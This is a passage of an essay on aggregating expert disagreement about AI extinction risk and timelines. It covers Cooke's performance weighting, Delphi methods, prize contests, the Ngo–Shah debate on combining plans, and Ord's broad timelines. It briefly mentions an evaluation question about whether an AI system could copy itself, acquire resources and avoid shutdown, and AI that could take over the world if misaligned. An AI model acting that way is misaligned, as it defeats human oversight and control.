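Private answers can't remove influence that reached people earlier. If all twelve members read the same forecaster last year, his views will already influence their first-round answers. Anonymity also fails if one member is known for an unusual estimate, since everybody will recognise who wrote 99%.

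Discussion may not change estimates much either. In the persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters worked in teams for months, but their estimates of extinction risk hardly converged. If a group's estimates do converge, the Zurich experiments suggest that this is weak evidence of greater accuracy. A group should therefore keep its members' first answers and publish the spread of estimates from before and after discussion, so that readers can see how much of the agreement existed before anyone talked.

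### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method for giving more accurate experts more weight. Organisers mix the questions they care about with test questions. They know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate, a low value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

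If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall below her low value 5% of the time, between the low value and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the high value 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. With pᵢ for these four expected shares, sᵢ for the shares that actually occurred and N for the number of test questions, the organisers calculate:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

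This is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance (from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Her weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how informative she is, which rises as her ranges get narrower. Experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold get no weight.

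Suppose one expert answers ten test questions and the truth falls into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Her calibration score is 0.83. A second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so his counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and his score is 0.0018. To get the same weight, he would need an information score about 460 times hers, but experts' information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of about three. This penalty is severe, given how often experts' 90% ranges miss half the time.

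Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions, scored the weighted forecast on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. On an index that multiplies calibration by informativeness, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 0.1%.

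Performance weighting's advantage came from its narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting but somewhat less well calibrated on the held-out questions. A factory ordering parts may accept that tradeoff, but a group preparing for a catastrophe might prefer the wider ranges, since it would suffer most from an outcome it had treated as nearly impossible.

Test questions are harder to find for AI than for an ordinary engineering problem. They have to be similar enough to the real question that doing well on them predicts doing well on it, and the experts mustn't be able to look up the answers. Organisers could use next year's benchmark scores and company revenues, or evaluation results that a laboratory hasn't published, although its own staff might know those. If the questions all cover the same period of fast progress, they may also amount to a single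 test.

For timelines, test questions are still a better guide than reputation. A group with too few questions to calculate exact weights can average the forecasts of a small number of top performers. For extinction, test questions offer almost no help so far, because participants' accuracy on the persuasion tournament's short-term questions was nearly unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable*, which favours deferring quite a lot to superforecasters, acknowledges the related problem that a question about extinction never resolves. Forecasters therefore never lose points for saying 0.1% to look sensible or 50% to look serious.

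### Inviting people to disagree

A group can also ask for criticism directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2024 adversarial collaboration between concerned experts and sceptics. The best question for both sides was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would conclude that a leading AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected even this answer to close very little of the gap between the two sides.

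The collaboration hardly changed anyone's estimate, but it showed outsiders that much of the dispute is about when the danger comes. A smaller group may only need to ask the person with the extreme estimate and his best-informed critic what could happen within a year that would change their minds, and by how much.

Two foundations have tried offering money for criticism of their views. In September 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. It published the estimates it wanted people to challenge, including a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. FTX collapsed in November, before anyone had won, and the fund closed.

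Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest on nearly the same questions in 2023 and gave $225,000 to six entries. Most of the winners argued that AGI was further off or less dangerous than many people in the field believed. In one, three economists pointed out that people who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect AGI. Long-term rates were low, which suggested to the economists that investors did not expect AGI within 30 years.

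The judges stressed that they didn't accept everything in the winning entries and had liked some for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected. They didn't publish their probabilities from before and after the contest, so outsiders can't tell how much it changed their minds. The contest showed that a foundation known for taking AI risk seriously would pay people to disagree with it, which might encourage critics who had kept quiet for fear of losing grants.

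Prizes are also subject to Goodhart's law, because entrants learn to write what judges find persuasive. The Future Fund's best idea may have been to publish its probabilities, which is free and lets critics see exactly what they have to refute.

### Combining estimates or combining plans

Ngo thinks groups often combine opinions too early. He suggests that a group first work out what each person's worldview (the connected beliefs behind that person's forecasts and recommendations) implies the group should do. The group would then combine these plans, for example by giving each a share of the budget, instead of averaging everyone's estimates and making a single plan from the averages.

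One of his reasons is that averaging one question at a time can produce a conclusion that nobody would accept. To put numbers on one of his examples, suppose someone is thinking of applying to a demanding university. One adviser gives her a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there if she does. Another gives her 10% and 90%. Both think she has a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. If she averages their answers to each question, she gets 50% and 50%, and concludes that her chance of both is 25%.

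A funder could make the same mistake with AI by combining Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger with someone else's estimate of how much research can reduce it. Yudkowsky has little hope for most existing research, so his views as a whole support funding it less than his estimate of the danger alone would suggest.

The funder could instead average only the advisers' final estimates of how much good a grant would do, but then the adviser who makes the biggest claims can largely determine the result. Suppose one adviser, with 30% of the weight, thinks a project would reduce the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, and another, with 70%, thinks the reduction would be 0.001 points. The average is about 3 points, or 3,000 times the second adviser's estimate. If the funder instead splits the budget between their plans by the same weights, the first adviser controls 30% of it whatever he claims.

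Ngo developed this idea while arguing with Shah about how much Yudkowsky's overconfidence matters. He considered an organisation devoted to helping Yudkowsky work, and assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's central claims were right. Yudkowsky might give these a 90% chance, and Ngo gave them 10%. A funder who fully adopted Yudkowsky's view would value the organisation nine times as much as one who fully adopted Ngo's. But a sensible funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and then give it 30% of the weight:

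0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

That is about twice Ngo's own 0.1, a difference he considers small compared with the other uncertainties in funding alignment research.

Shah thought this was a bad way to estimate value. His example was whether treating people for intestinal worms does more good than giving them cash. If one person is 70% sure that the supporters of worm treatment are right and another is 50% sure, then under Ngo's method they differ by a factor of only 1.4. The method leaves out how much good the treatment would do if its supporters are right.

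Shah also argued that estimates can greatly change priorities. If AI is 99.99% likely to end humanity, preventing a pandemic that would do the same matters only in the one case in 10,000 where humanity survives AI, so the value of that work falls by a factor of 10,000. On Shah's own estimate, which was below 50%, it falls by a factor of less than two. A funder deciding whether to move nearly all her biosecurity money to AI would therefore get very different answers from the two men.

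Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky really believed 99.99%. He guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, and thought the higher figure didn't account for the possibility that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. At 95%, the work to prevent pandemics keeps a twentieth of its value. The ten-thousandfold loss also requires the funder to defer almost completely. If she gives 30% of the weight to 99.99% and 70% to an estimate of 10%, her average is 37%, and the work keeps 63% of its value, compared with 90% without Yudkowsky's estimate.

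By the end, Shah agreed that splitting resources between advisers' plans was a reasonable way to defer, but he thought the weights still mattered a lot. Cutting an adviser's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 takes a fifth of the total budget away from his plan. Ngo replied that people representing different worldviews could bargain, trading influence over decisions they cared little about for more influence over the ones they cared about most. Shah answered that bargaining may avoid waste, but everyone wants money and time, and giving more to one plan leaves less for the others.

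Shah seems right about the weights. Ngo's method removes the need to compare the advisers' claims about how much good they can do, but the group still has to decide how far to trust each adviser, which was the original problem. Judging advisers by their past advice, as Ngo would like, is harder than judging them by their predictions, because someone who gets advice on a dozen possible careers will pursue only one and never learn how good the advice about the others was.

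Splitting the budget works best when a group has money to divide and its advisers disagree about how much good each option does. It doesn't help a government decide whether to ban superintelligence, because a partial ban may be useless to both sides. One commenter objected that Ngo treats worldviews as indivisible, when people should find the particular claims that conflict and ask where each one holds. Ngo agreed that this is better when people have the time and knowledge, but beginners who defer usually lack both.

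### Planning for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord applies a similar idea to dates in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that since well-informed experts still disagree, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of adopting short or long timelines. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

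Ord shows how much of a forecast is lost when people repeat a single year from it. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would first match top human experts at nearly all mental work during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% during later ones. A group that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term, by Kokotajlo's estimate.

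Toby Ord warns government ministers in particular against treating uncertainty about AGI timelines as permission to assume whichever plausible date they like, or as a reason to wait until the experts agree, because by then it would be too late for most kinds of preparation. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he also says it is a mistake to choose the plan with the least potential for regret instead of the one with the greatest impact.

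Ord argues that groups should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early, because they are least ready for that, but should also keep some projects that take years to produce results. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Starting a research field or an organisation can be worth even more if there is time for it to grow. Planning for a later arrival also means planning for a different world, perhaps with other leading companies, high unemployment and much stronger public feeling about AI, so a policy that seems hopeless today may become possible.

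One reader agreed with much of this but still thought most people should focus on early dates. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He expected work aimed at early dates to be fairly useful even if AI came later, and more useful than work aimed at late dates would be if AI came early. Another reader doubted that groups were preparing for early dates as well as Ord believes. He had seen almost no research explaining how anyone would solve problems other than alignment in time.

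The argument holds for a wide range of forecasts, but not for all of them. Suppose a long project would do three times as much good as a short one if it finished before transformative AI arrived, and no good otherwise. The long project is then the better choice if its chance of finishing in time is more than one in three. Ord's figures give a five-year project an 80% chance. A forecaster's estimate of a 75% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years leaves the project only a 25% chance, so anyone who fully adopted that view should choose the short project. A group that gives both views equal weight gets 52.5% and should choose the long one. The more weight a group gives to early dates, the larger a long project's benefits have to be to justify starting it.

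### A procedure for one extreme estimate

Suppose the twelve people in the earlier example run a small foundation and have to decide how to respond to the researcher who says 90%. They could proceed as follows.

1. Write down exactly what the 90% refers to, and by when. *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable* notes that a superforecaster figure of 0.4% is for human extinction alone and leaves out loss of control and the deaths of a billion people. Averaging estimates of different events makes no sense, and nobody needs an experiment to show this.
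2. Have every member write a private estimate, with their sources, before any discussion. The Delphi studies and the experiments on social influence support this step, although they used questions with known answers.
3. Group the estimates by source while the numbers are still hidden. Experiments show that people often fail to notice shared sources, but deciding where one source ends and another begins is a matter of judgement.
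4. Ask someone who understands the case for 90% to explain it and a well-informed critic to reply, then let everyone revise in private. There is good evidence that exchanging reasons helps on ordinary questions. On extinction, the adversarial collaboration suggests that few people will move far.
5. Calculate the average with and without the extreme estimate. By source it is 40% with the 90% and 23% without it. Scored forecasts can justify unequal weights for timelines, but for extinction the members have to rely on their own judgement of the arguments.
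6. List the decisions that would differ between 23% and 40%. If a grant looks worthwhile at both, the members can make it without settling their dispute. For the rest, they could divide the budget between plans or prefer steps that they can reverse. This is Ngo's and Ord's reasoning, and it hasn't had an experimental test in groups like this one.
7. Keep the first answers, add some forecasts that will resolve within a year, and set a date to look at them again. After a few years the foundation will have the scored records that it lacked in the fifth step, at least for timelines.
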